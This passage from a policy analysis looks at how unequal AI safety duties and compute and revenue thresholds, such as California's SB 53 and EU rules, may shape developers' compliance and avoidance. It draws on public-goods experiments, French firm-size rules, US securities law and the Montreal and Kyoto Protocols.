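Later experiments found more crowding out than Andreoni did. Sutter and Weck-Hannemann, in *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis when Taxation Is Endogenous*, repeated his conditions and found that a required contribution crowded out voluntary giving almost completely. Chan, Godby and colleagues (2002), in *Crowding Out Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods*, tested two sizes of required contribution and could reject complete crowding out in only one of three comparisons, the one closest to Andreoni's design.

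Studies of actual charitable donations point the other way. The studies Andreoni reviewed found that each dollar of government support reduced private gifts by 5 to 28 cents, although one later study cited by Keser and colleagues put the reduction at about 50 cents. Andreoni attributes the difference between the laboratory and donation results to influences that laboratory experiments remove, such as sympathy, social pressure and commitment to a cause. The laboratory figures are therefore a better guide to anonymized incident reports than to work that developers publish under their own names.

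The donation figures also differ from Andreoni's results in who had to contribute. A government grant to a charity resembles safety work that someone else must do, whereas Andreoni's players had to give more themselves and knew that the others did too. Neither case isolates how Minor responds when the law requires more of Major alone.

### Rules that ask more of the rich

Keser and colleagues gave players different amounts of money and different binding minimum contributions. Their 160 students played in groups of four for 25 rounds. In every round, one player received 10 tokens, two received 15 and one received 20. A player earned 2 units of money for each token they kept, and all four players earned 1 unit each for every token in the fund. Every rule required the group to contribute 24 tokens in total, but the rules divided this total differently among the players. The contributions and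 crowding out below are averages for the first 20 rounds.

| Rule | Poorest must give | Middle two must each give | Richest must give | Group gives | Crowding out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 36.4 | Not applicable |
| Equal amounts | 6 | 6 | 6 | 38.7 | 90% |
| Equal percentages | 4 | 6 | 8 | 40.2 | 84% |
| Higher percentages for richer players | 2 | 6 | 10 | 44.7 | 65% |

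Only the last rule raised contributions significantly above the level without a minimum. Its advantage over equal percentages was not statistically significant with ten groups under each rule, so the ranking of the rules by their averages is uncertain. Players under the last rule gave about 58% of the money left after their compulsory contribution, close to the 61% given when nothing was compulsory. Under equal amounts, players gave only 41% of what was left.

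Under the last rule, the poorest players had to give only 2 tokens, but they gave an average of 5.7 in the first round, compared with 6.3 when they had no duty. The richer players were less inclined than under the other rules to cut back when others gave a smaller share. Keser and colleagues conclude that the richer players accepted the poorest player's low contributions and followed the norm that the rule expressed.

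The middle players help separate the effect of a player's own duty from the effect of the other players' duties. They had to give 6 tokens under all three rules with a minimum, yet the more cooperative half of them gave significantly more under the last rule than under the other two. In the experiment by Riedel and Schildberg-Hörisch, the partner's duty made no measurable difference, but the two players were identical, so the lighter duty had no evident justification. In the groups of four, players could see that those with more money had to give more.

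Major might think its heavier duty is fair because it has more revenue, or arbitrary because its model is no more capable than Minor's. Even if Major thought the difference in duties was arbitrary, the two-player experiment gives little reason to expect that this alone would make it do less.

An unequal rule can also make consent easier to get, as in the shared-goods example. Without a minimum contribution, the poorest player earned 43.3 units of money per round and the richest earned 50.8. When the minimum was the same amount for everyone, the poorest player earned slightly less, 42.3, and the richest earned 57.1. When the minimum was a higher percentage for richer players, the poorest earned 52.2 and the richest earned 53.2. Both earned more on average than without a minimum, although the richest player's gain was not statistically significant.

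The richest player did best when every player had the same minimum contribution, and people seem to vote for the schemes that benefit them. Keser and colleagues report that Gallier and colleagues (2014) had players vote on several minimum-contribution schemes. Poorer players mostly chose one that equalized earnings, while richer players mostly chose one that equalized contributions. Anthropic's support for exempting smaller companies from SB 53 doesn't fit this pattern, perhaps because the company was already doing much of what the law would require and so had little to lose.

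Votes settle which rule applies, but in many schemes each player can also refuse to join. *Voluntary Partnerships for Equally Sharing Contribution Costs* describes a game in which players chose whether to join a partnership that split contribution costs equally. The published version lists 232 participants across three treatments. More of them were willing to join than pure self-interest would predict, and partners gave much more than outsiders. This gap does not prove that membership made anyone give more, because generous people may have been more willing to join. A considerable share of participants never wanted to be partners, and a voluntary pact among AI developers would have to account for companies that also prefer to stay out.

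Great inequality can undermine cooperation. If one player in the groups of four had 32 of the 60 tokens, that player would earn 64 units by keeping them all, even if nobody else gave anything, but only 60 if everyone gave everything. In *Rich man and Lazarus*, an earlier experiment by Keser and others, one player had more than the other three combined. Groups gave significantly less than when the players had equal or only slightly unequal amounts, and players shifted from giving equal percentages to giving equal amounts.

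The gap between Major's $2 billion and Minor's almost empty accounts looks more like this last case than like 20 tokens against 10. The results that favor asking more of the rich come from mildly unequal groups, so they may not hold for two companies so far apart. But the fund in these games benefits every player equally. If Major has more at stake in shared safety than Minor does, it has a reason to contribute that the richest player lacked.

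### What students cannot show about companies

In the experiments by Keser and colleagues, Riedel and Schildberg-Hörisch, and Galbiati and Vertova, participants earned an average of €14 to €19 for sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. A student can give away half of that without justifying it to anyone, whereas a chief executive who delayed a model to pay for safety work that rivals could use would have to answer to a board and investors. The amounts students give are therefore a poor guide to what companies will give. The differences between treatments are more useful, provided companies respond to a duty in the same direction as students do.

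Companies may not respond to rules for the same reasons as students. Students may obey a weakly enforced rule because they would feel bad about breaking it. A company has no such feelings, though its employees might. But its lawyers may insist on obeying a statute whether or not it carries a fine. If so, the experiments underestimate how well Minor will comply with its light duties. Lawyers can also find the least expensive way to comply, which is easier when the duty is a risk assessment of unspecified depth than when it is a number of tokens, as in the experiments.

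The lack of rivalry between players is a more serious problem. As in the models of shared goods, no player could use the tokens it kept against another. A real developer in Major's position could have a commercial reason to cut its safety work even if it felt no resentment. The finding that heavily burdened players ignored a partner's lighter duty is therefore less reliable when developers compete strongly. It applies best to work that costs little and does not delay a product, such as incident reports.

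These experiments also did not test a full exemption. Whenever duties were unequal, the player with the lightest duty still had to give 20 of 100 tokens in the pairs, or 2 of 10 in the groups of four. That is closer to California's rules on incident reports than to its rules on safety frameworks, from which Minor is exempt. Contributions to the funds were also added together, so we can learn little from the results about weakest-link goods such as protection against theft.

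Finally, the experimenters chose how much money each player had, and no player could change it. Keser and colleagues warn that if players had to earn their money, minimums that rise with wealth could discourage work, as a tax might. They cite two public-goods experiments in which earning the money made no difference to giving. Those results do not settle the matter for AI developers, because none of the students could avoid a heavier duty by staying poor. A developer with revenue just under $500 million can avoid one by delaying a sale until January.

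## How firms behave near a size or compute threshold

The students in these experiments could not change how much money they started with, but a company can change its size, or appear to. Economists have found that French and American companies respond to size thresholds in labor and financial law, although much of the French response was probably a change in reported rather than actual size. For most AI developers, holding down revenue would cost far more than it saved, so they are more likely to avoid the compute threshold than the revenue threshold.

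### How researchers detect avoidance

A notch is a threshold at which the total cost of compliance jumps. If safety duties cost a company $5 million a year once its revenue passes $500 million, a company with $501 million is worse off than one with $499 million. An ordinary income tax has no such jump, because a higher rate applies only to income above the threshold, so earning more always leaves the taxpayer with more.

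Firms that would have ended up slightly above a threshold have a reason to stop just below it. If enough of them do, the result is bunching, an excess of firms just below the threshold. To measure the excess, researchers estimate how many firms of each size there would have been without the rule. The number of firms usually falls smoothly as size increases, so they fit a curve to the firms far from the threshold and compare it with the actual numbers nearby. If the rule is costly, there should be more firms than the curve predicts just below the threshold and fewer just above it.

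Researchers can use the width of the gap in firm sizes just above the threshold to estimate the cost of complying, which no company reports. The largest firm that still prefers to shrink to the threshold gives up some profit by doing so, and that profit should roughly equal the cost of complying. The method assumes that researchers have measured size correctly.

### The French 50-employee rule

A French firm that reached 50 employees had to set up an elected works council with its own budget, form a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and follow a special procedure for larger layoffs. In tax data for 1994 to 2000, Gourio and Roys (2013), in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, counted 9,916 cases of a firm with 49 employees and 4,140 with 50. Firms at 49 also tended to stay there, with a 34% chance of reporting the same number the next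 year, compared with 17% for firms with 40 employees and 11% for firms with 59.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used tax returns from all French firms between 1995 and 2007, and based their main estimates on manufacturers. They found more firms than expected just below 50 employees, a gap from there to about 59, and fewer than expected at every larger size. The lasting shortfall suggested a cost that grew with each worker, equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labor, or about €13,900 a year for a firm with 59 employees. As a check, they estimated from company accounts that the owners of such a firm earned about €13,500 more than the owners of a firm with 49. This roughly offset the cost, so a manager would have had little reason to prefer one size to the other.

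The rule's estimated total cost to France was 3.4% of GDP. Most of this came from unemployment, because French wages could not fall far enough to offset the cost. With fully flexible wages, the loss would have been 1.3%. Nearly all of that is the cost of compliance, assuming the works councils and committees benefited nobody. The loss of output from having workers in the wrong firms was only 0.02% of GDP, so even very visible bunching can do little economic damage.

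Gourio and Roys estimated a much lower cost from similar data. They suspected that much of the burden was a one-off cost of learning the rules and setting up the committees. If so, firms that had already paid it should be less reluctant to grow past 49 employees again. In the full data, firms with 49 employees outnumbered those with 50 by 2.4 to 1. Among firms that had previously had more than 55 employees, the ratio was about 1.5 to 1. They estimated the one-off cost at about a year's average salary and the continuing cost as equivalent to a 0.04% payroll tax. Writing a first safety framework could be a similar one-off cost for an AI developer, but Illinois's yearly audit will be a continuing cost.

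Some firms that reported 49 employees on their tax forms may have had more. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, reconstructed each firm's headcount from the social security records that employers must file for every worker. The spike at 49 disappeared in the reconstructed data. Near the threshold, the share of firms that declared fewer employees than the records showed rose from about 50% to 70%. Firms just above the threshold were unusually likely to leave out exactly enough employees to report 49 (one if they had 50, two if they had 51), and some firms left out more than 20.

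Firms benefited from understating their headcount. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% at a declared headcount of 50, but did not jump at an actual headcount of 50. The declared figure was public, but unions and employees could not see the records needed to check it. Askenazy and colleagues found no sign that labor inspectors verified firms' sizes, and a false headcount on the tax form normally carried no penalty.

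Garicano and colleagues had considered this objection and doubted that misreporting could explain much. The state threatened liars with heavy fines and prison, and it employed 2,190 inspectors in 2009. The researchers also noted that investment per worker, which firms had no reason to misreport, rose around the threshold, as expected if firms were buying machines instead of hiring. They still saw a drop at 50 workers in the social security data, though it was weaker.

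Askenazy and colleagues seem to be right about the spike, because random errors in the records would not leave out exactly enough workers to bring firms down to 49. It is less clear whether the rule slowed growth. Firms that understated their size did not grow more slowly afterwards than similar firms that reported 50 or more, but the understating firms had been growing faster beforehand, so the comparison cannot rule out an effect.

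| Study | Source of firm size | Estimated cost to firms | Estimated effect on the economy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Garicano and colleagues | Mainly tax returns | Equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labor | Loss of 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% with flexible wages |
| Gourio and Roys | Tax returns | One year's average salary, plus a 0.04% payroll tax | Loss of 0.27% of output, or 0.02–0.03% if the number of firms can change |
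| Askenazy and colleagues | Social security records | No overall estimate | Little sign of slower growth |

Askenazy and colleagues also question whether a firm's avoidance of a rule shows how much the rule costs it. A manager may dislike sharing authority with a works council even if the council doesn't hurt the firm. An AI company's founder might feel the same way about an outside auditor. Much of the drop in profits they observed at 50 declared employees was money that went to workers, a loss to the owners but not necessarily to society.

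### American audit and banking rules

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires American public companies to document and test their internal financial controls and to have an outside auditor check the result. Much of the cost is fixed, so it is proportionally highest for small companies. Regulators repeatedly postponed these requirements for companies with less than $75 million in "public float," the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted these companies from the auditor's check.

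Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used the delay as a natural experiment, since companies above and below the size threshold had to comply at different times. Compliance made companies report earnings more conservatively, but it was costly and, on balance, lowered the market value of small firms. Companies near the threshold therefore had something to gain by staying under it.

There is evidence that some did so during the delay. Compared with similar firms, they invested less, paid more cash to shareholders, reduced the number of shares held by outsiders and announced more bad news. Cutting investment to stay small is a real loss, but a company can also keep its float down by rearranging its finances. *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016) considers one such method, borrowing instead of issuing new shares.

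The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 placed heavier requirements on American banks at $10 billion in total assets and again at $50 billion. A bank just under a threshold can slow its lending to stay below it, but it can also buy a competitor and cross by a wide margin, which spreads the fixed costs of compliance over a much larger business. Similarly, an AI start-up approaching $500 million in revenue could sell itself to a large developer that already has a safety framework and the staff to maintain it. The start-up would face the stricter requirements at once, because the state laws count affiliates' revenue, but the extra cost of compliance might be small.

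### Would a developer hold down its revenue?

*More on SB 53*, a critique written before the bill passed, cites the French rule as a warning that California's $500 million threshold could distort companies' growth. How likely this is depends mainly on how fast a company is growing.

Suppose the heavier duties apply above $500 million in revenue and cost $5 million a year, and a developer's profit before that cost is 10% of revenue. At $500 million in revenue, it makes $50 million. At $550 million, it makes $55 million but spends $5 million on compliance, which again leaves $50 million. At any revenue between these two figures, it makes less than it would have by stopping at $500 million.

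| Yearly growth in revenue | Time to make up for a $5 million cost | Time to make up for a $20 million cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 2 years | 6.9 years |
| 30% | 4 months | 15 months |
| Revenue doubles | 7 weeks | 6 months |
| Revenue triples | 1 month | 4 months |

A company growing at 5% a year might reasonably hold back for a while. If its revenue were on course for $525 million, stopping at $500 million would cost it $2.5 million in profit and save $5 million. A developer whose revenue is about to triple from $400 million to $1.2 billion would lose $70 million in profit by stopping at $500 million, to save the same $5 million.

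The 10% margin is an assumption, and many AI developers lose money. Such a company gives up no current profit by turning customers away, but its valuation probably falls by much more. If investors valued it at ten times its revenue, losing $50 million in sales would reduce its valuation by $500 million.

Postponing a sale is much cheaper than losing it. A developer that expected to end the year with $510 million in revenue could sign a $10 million contract in January instead of December and put off the heavier duties for a year. But few fast-growing companies would land close enough to the threshold to do this. If a company's revenue triples every year, it has only about a 2% chance of landing between $500 million and $510 million in the year it crosses, and about a 9% chance of landing between $500 million and $550 million. Revenue bunching is therefore more likely among slow-growing developers,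 perhaps those settled in a specialized market.

Companies deliberately staying below the threshold would also be hard to detect statistically. The law professor Dhammika Dharmapala collected about 161,000 yearly company records for *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Securities Regulation* (2016), which studied whether companies cluster just below the $75 million audit threshold. So few companies train models above 10^26 FLOP that finding one or two of them just below $500 million would not prove they were avoiding the threshold.

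### Why compute is easier to hold down

Before each training run, a developer chooses how much compute to use. If it planned to use 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, it could cut the run by 5% and stay below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The model would be slightly weaker, but the run would cost about 5% less. A developer that planned to use 3 × 10^26 FLOP would have to give up much more, about two-thirds of its planned compute.

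Minor would gain little from such a cut in California, because it would escape only the lighter duties. A company that already has more than $500 million in revenue from any line of business would take on all of Major's duties as soon as it began its first large training run. *More on SB 53* cites an estimate that about 9,100 American companies had sales above that level in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. Most would never train a frontier model, because licensing one is much cheaper.

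Small developers have a stronger reason to limit their compute in the European Union, where crossing 10^25 FLOP brings the heavier duties regardless of revenue. But staying below that threshold gives less protection, because the Commission can still designate a model as subject to those duties.

As with the French one-off cost, the incentive to stay below the threshold is strongest before a company first crosses it. Once a company has trained one model above 10^26 FLOP, it is a frontier developer under SB 53, and training a smaller model later does not change that. It could still avoid a transparency report for a particular model by keeping that model below the threshold.

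### Getting a strong model from less training compute

A firm can stay below a compute threshold without settling for a much weaker model. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) lists several ways to improve a model without a matching increase in training compute, including cleaner data and better algorithms. In one of its examples, Llama-3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth as many weights. Cohere develops AI models and so has an interest in how lawmakers set thresholds, but these techniques are widely used. Cohere also warned that developers might game a compute threshold instead of dealing with the risks.

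Distillation trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher, to transfer some of the teacher's ability. The teacher may have taken far more compute to train. If Minor had trained its own teacher with more than 10^26 FLOP, it would already be a frontier developer. Distilling another company's model could keep Minor below the threshold, because Minor would not have done the large training run itself.

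A developer can also make a model more capable by using more computation each time someone uses it, for example by having it reason at length before answering, search documents or call other software. This computation does not count toward a training threshold. The developer pays for it with every answer, so it is affordable for a company with few customers but expensive for one with millions. A small developer could therefore offer a few clients, or use internally, a more capable system than its training compute would suggest.

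Developers have some discretion in how they count compute. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) point out that a developer could leave out the compute it spent on preparing data, on a teacher model or on versions it discarded. It could also release a half-finished model publicly, then treat it as a free resource and count only the remaining work. Several companies could also divide the training among themselves. As with the French headcount, the company does the counting, the definition is complicated, and outsiders seldom have the records to check the result.

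Rules for counting compute can also discourage safety work. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning toward the total, and its wording makes no exception for training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. A developer that had used 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore cross the threshold by using another 2 × 10^24 on safety training. Casper and colleagues would exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, although they acknowledge that it can be hard to separate from work that also makes a model more capable. Only a developer very close to the threshold would face this choice, but it is one of the few ways a threshold could directly reduce voluntary safety work.

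### Building on someone else's model

A developer can reduce its own training compute most by starting with a model that another company has already trained. Whether this keeps the developer below the threshold depends on whether the law also counts the compute used to train the original model.

The natural reading of SB 53 is that it counts only the company's own compute, but it also says that the total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications." A reader of *More on SB 53* asked why someone who fine-tunes a model would not have to count its original training. If they did, a hobbyist who made a tiny change to an open frontier model would become a frontier developer, which the legislature probably did not intend. But the natural reading leaves a large gap, because a company that modifies another developer's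 model would not have to count the compute originally used to train it.

SB 1047, the vetoed predecessor of SB 53, had a separate test for fine-tuned models. According to Pistillo and colleagues, it would have covered a model that a developer made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million. The European guidelines instead set the threshold at one-third of the original model's compute. The table applies each rule to a company modifying an open model that cost more than $100 million and took 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP to train.

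| Rule | Company adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Company adds 4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, counting only the company's own compute | Not a frontier developer | Not a frontier developer |
| SB 53, counting the original run as well | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | New model not covered | New model covered if the work cost more than $10 million |
| EU guidelines | Not a provider | Provider |

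On the natural reading of SB 53, the company could train another developer's model with a further 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP without becoming a frontier developer. The finished model would have taken more than 2 × 10^26 FLOP in total, over twice the threshold. The company can do this only while someone else publishes frontier models or agrees to license them for further training. If the original developer is large, it will have assessed the model before the modification, but that assessment may not hold for the modified version.

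### How long a compute gap lasts

Staying below a compute threshold also limits a developer less over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. The rate of improvement is uncertain, so the table uses three assumed rates. At a threefold yearly improvement, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP a year from now. The number of years needed to cut the required compute tenfold is the logarithm of 10 divided by the logarithm of the yearly improvement factor.

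| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Time to close a threefold gap | Time to close a tenfold gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 1 year | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 7 months | 1.3 years |
| 60 times | 3 months | 7 months |

The European threshold is one-tenth of the American ones. At the slowest of these rates of efficiency improvement, a developer would wait about two years before it could train the equivalent of today's 10^26 FLOP model below the European threshold. At the fastest, it would wait seven months. The developer that wanted to use 3 × 10^26 FLOP but stopped at 10^26 would be three months to a year behind its original plan.

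The argument that smaller developers pose less danger because they are behind the frontier depends on how far behind they are. With a two-year lag, other companies and governments would have time to prepare for a new capability before lightly regulated developers could reproduce it. A seven-month lag leaves much less time, so weak security or safeguards at those developers would matter more.

The fastest rate probably overstates how quickly followers can improve on their own. If part of the improvement comes from distillation, they must wait for someone else to train a stronger model. The leaders can also use better algorithms in their own large runs, so a company that stays below the threshold may keep matching older leading models without catching up with the newest. Its models would still eventually reach any fixed level of danger while the threshold stayed the same.

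### No documented case among AI developers

No AI developer is known to have limited its revenue, shrunk a training run or restructured its work to stay below a legal safety threshold. The closest example is DeepSeek's accounting for its V3 model. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million, but Casper and colleagues note that this left out the cost of training R1, the stronger model that V3 had learned from. The omission made V3 look cheaper to develop, but they do not claim that DeepSeek was trying to avoid a law.

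The state laws are so new that the lack of cases is only weak evidence that developers do not avoid thresholds. Developers also have ordinary reasons to train smaller models, such as lower running costs and faster answers, so even a run of 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the threshold, would not be proof of avoidance. Internal documents or a whistleblower could provide that proof. A company that stayed below the threshold on purpose would have reason to say little about how it trained its models, so other developers and the public would lose information it might otherwise have published.

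## Unequal duties and participation in other fields

The state laws bind every frontier developer, even if they require little of the small ones. But countries can refuse to join a treaty, and companies can ignore a voluntary program, so their decisions show whether lighter duties for some members keep others in or drive them away. The Montreal and Kyoto Protocols both required less of poorer countries. Nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol and complied with it, but Kyoto never bound the United States, and Canada later withdrew. American industry programs also show that members sometimes do no more after joining than outsiders do.

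### Two treaties that asked less of poorer countries

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer, and the extra sunlight that gets through causes skin cancer. In September 1987 more than 60 countries met in Montreal to negotiate limits. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, recounts that industrialized countries agreed to halve CFCs by 1998 and then, in 1990, to eliminate them by 2000.

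India and China objected that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had been responsible for more than 90% of CFCs. The negotiators responded with a grace period. The original text of UNEP's *Article 5* let a developing country delay each limit by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year and stayed below that amount during the delay. The later *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* set dates for other chemicals, including January 2016 for the start of a duty on developing countries.

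Richer countries also created a fund, initially of $400 million, to help poorer ones comply. According to slides from the National Academies, it covered "agreed incremental costs," meaning the expenses that compliance added. Members could not trade CFCs, or products that used them, with countries outside the treaty. Each new member therefore shrank the market left to outsiders, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* (2021).

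The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 required industrialized countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by an average of about 5% from the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. Developing countries had no targets and no date for adopting them. The treaty also had no trade sanctions. The Clinton administration signed it in 1998 but never asked the Senate to ratify it. In 2001 President George W. Bush rejected it, complaining that it exempted 80% of the world and would harm the American economy.

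Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol and accepted a target 6% below its 1990 emissions. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) reports that Canada's emissions were 25% above their 1990 level by 2005. The government that ratified the treaty never adopted the policies needed to comply, and its successor gave up on the target. Canada announced in December 2011 that it would withdraw, and it left a year later.

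By the time Sunstein wrote, 183 countries had ratified the Montreal Protocol, and global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95%. More than 130 countries had ratified the Kyoto Protocol, but in 2003 ten of the 15 European Union members with individual targets were well short of them. Greenhouse gas emissions from industrialized countries as a group had fallen by 5.9% since 1990, slightly more than Kyoto required, mostly because the economies of Central and Eastern Europe had shrunk. These figures predate the years when the targets applied, so they do not show which countries eventually complied.

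### Why one treaty did better

Lighter duties for developing countries cannot explain the difference by themselves, because both treaties had them. The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously in 1988. In 1997 it voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that did not commit developing countries to limits in the same period as the United States. The Montreal Protocol would not have met that condition, because it gave developing countries a ten-year delay.

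Sunstein's explanation is that Montreal was a good bargain for the United States and Kyoto looked like a bad one. The table gives the estimates he cites, which come from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for Montreal and mainly from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer for Kyoto.

| Treaty | Cost to the United States | Benefit to it if all members comply | Benefit to it if it acts alone |
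| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Montreal (1985 dollars) | $21 billion | $3,575 billion | $1,373 billion |
| Kyoto (1990 dollars) | $325 billion | $12 billion | About zero |

On these figures, each dollar the United States spent on replacing CFCs would have earned it about $65 in benefits even if no other country acted, so it had little reason to care that India would start ten years later. Under Kyoto, a dollar would have earned it about four cents if every member complied. Both sets of figures are uncertain, and Sunstein uses them to show what officials believed at the time, not what the treaties were worth.

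CFCs were cheap to replace. The United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978 at little cost, and substitutes for other uses later turned out cheaper than expected. Fossil fuels had no comparable substitute. Magraw (2008) criticizes Sunstein for underestimating how many more activities cause climate change and how much more far-reaching the response must be. This criticism suggests that the difference in cost is even larger.

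However, the cost explanation and the exemption are related. Nordhaus and Boyer expected Kyoto to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, partly because emissions from China, India and other exempt countries would keep growing. The exemption therefore reduced the benefit the United States could expect for its money. Nobody can say whether including those countries would have won Senate approval for the treaty.

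Barrett puts more weight on enforcement. He argues that a climate treaty must get countries to join, make them comply and require substantial cuts, and that Kyoto did none of these. Countries that joined also risked "leakage," in which polluting industries move to places without limits. The United States' refusal to ratify loosened the duties of the remaining countries, because Canada and Japan, worried about leakage, then demanded generous credit for carbon absorbed by their forests before they would ratify.

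Barrett cites a dispute over steel as an example of enforcement that works. The United States imposed tariffs on steel in 2002, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The European Union then prepared tariffs on products such as Florida citrus fruit, to take effect in December 2003. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before that date, so the European tariffs never took effect.

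Two treaties are too few to show how much each explanation contributed. Different explanations may also apply to different members. The United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even without any sanction, whereas poorer countries, which did not expect the benefits to cover their costs, needed the fund more and had more to fear from the trade ban.

Montreal also provides some evidence of how a company responds when the law binds it before its rivals. After the American ban on CFCs in spray cans, European producers came to dominate CFC emissions. DuPont, the largest producer, had fought regulation in the 1970s, but in 1986 it supported an international freeze. Sunstein thinks it probably saw a market for substitutes in which American firms had an advantage. DuPont also warned that participation had to be broad, or production would move to countries outside the treaty. It responded to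 unequal duties by trying to have others regulated too, much as Major might lobby to have Minor regulated.

AI safety duties differ in cost as widely as the two treaties did. Most developers might accept a duty to report incidents even if others were exempt, but a pact that required only some of them to pause for a long time would probably meet the same objection as Kyoto.

### Who joined the 33/50 program

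The EPA's 33/50 program asked American companies to reduce their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. The program was named for its goals of a 33% cut from 1988 levels by 1992 and a 50% cut by 1995, according to Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*. More than 1,200 firms joined (Innes and Sam, 2008). The EPA did not promise members leniency or threaten non-members with extra scrutiny.

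Arora and Cason (1996), in *Why Do Firms Volunteer to Exceed Environmental Regulations*, found that large firms with the greatest toxic releases were the most likely to take part. Innes and Sam cite two other studies that also found larger firms more likely to join. In one of them, *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, Khanna and Damon (1999) studied the chemical industry and concluded that firms joined for public recognition and to avoid the costs of lawsuits and future regulation. A well-known company has more to gain from both.

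Members also seem to have reduced their releases by more than non-members did. Khanna and Damon found this, although members' reductions fell short of the program's goals. *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (Bi and Khanna, 2012) again found faster cuts among participants, but the difference shrank when the analysis used data on which firms had joined.

Participants did not always choose the best way to cut pollution. McGuire, Hoang and Prakash report in *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* that the program led firms to adopt more measures that deal with pollution after it arises, and that this effect outlasted the program. But the focus on results could crowd out better methods that prevent pollution. An AI developer that has pledged to reduce harmful answers might similarly add a filter to a finished model instead of training a safer one.

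The 33/50 program could achieve much with mostly large firms as members because those firms also released the most toxic chemicals. A similar program for AI developers would work less well if it attracted Major but not Minor, whose model is equally capable. Its results would also be harder to check. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) used data on toxic releases that factories had to report by law, because earlier research had found bias in companies' voluntary reports of greenhouse gas reductions. AI developers have no comparable figure for how much risk they have removed.

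### Responsible Care and the firms that joined it

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favorable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% ten years earlier, and most Americans did not distinguish one company from another. The industry's main trade association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of codes containing more than 100 management practices. Every member had to adopt the codes but could set its own targets, assess itself and proceed at its own pace. By the time of the main study of the program, the association had not expelled any member for failing to comply.

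That study, King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, covers 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, and weights each plant's emissions by their toxicity. Of these firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Firms were more likely to belong if they were larger, better known or specialized in chemicals, or if they polluted more than others of similar size in the same line of business.

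Members improved no faster than non-members, and their plants improved more slowly than similar plants elsewhere. This second difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox followed the same firms over time, but few firms joined or left after 1990, so there was little data for that test.

King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the program began. The table gives the change in how fast emissions fell each year, in percentage points. The figures for members come from adding two of King and Lenox's estimates.

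| Comparison | Non-members | Members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firms | 10.8 | 1.7 |
| The same firms over time | 11.9 | 1.1 |
| Plants | 13.1 | 5.7 |
| The same plants over time | 19.3 | 10.7 |

King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a "smoke screen." A careless firm could point to the codes when critics attacked it, while non-members could not and may have faced more pressure to improve. But members may also have reported their emissions more fully in 1990 or already made the easiest cuts, and the models explain only a small part of the differences between firms. The finding that members did no better than non-members is better supported than the finding that they did worse.

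In Responsible Care, large and well-known companies had the strongest reasons to join, but on average they contributed no measurably more than outsiders did. Major could therefore be the free-rider, though critics of the state laws might expect it to be Minor. Major's signature on a voluntary pact would be weak evidence of effort unless somebody checked its work.

The chemical industry later introduced a new mandatory security program that included third-party verification, an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King names outside pressure and impartial checks as features of programs that work.

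### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that ran a commercial nuclear plant joined. Membership therefore did not depend on company size, and researchers have no non-members to compare with members.

The main evidence is Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, which King and Lenox summarize. Rees concluded that INPO was highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. He also described conditions that the chemical industry lacked: there were few operators, regulation limited competition between them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stood behind INPO as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet." INPO twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant. Each time, the commission then did its own inspection, and in one case it ordered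 a shutdown.

It is impossible to tell from one industry, without a comparison group, how much of the improvement came from INPO. Government rules and the operators' fear of another accident could have produced some of it. Still, the contrast with Responsible Care suggests that peer pressure works better when a regulator can act on what the peers find.

### An end to the lighter duty

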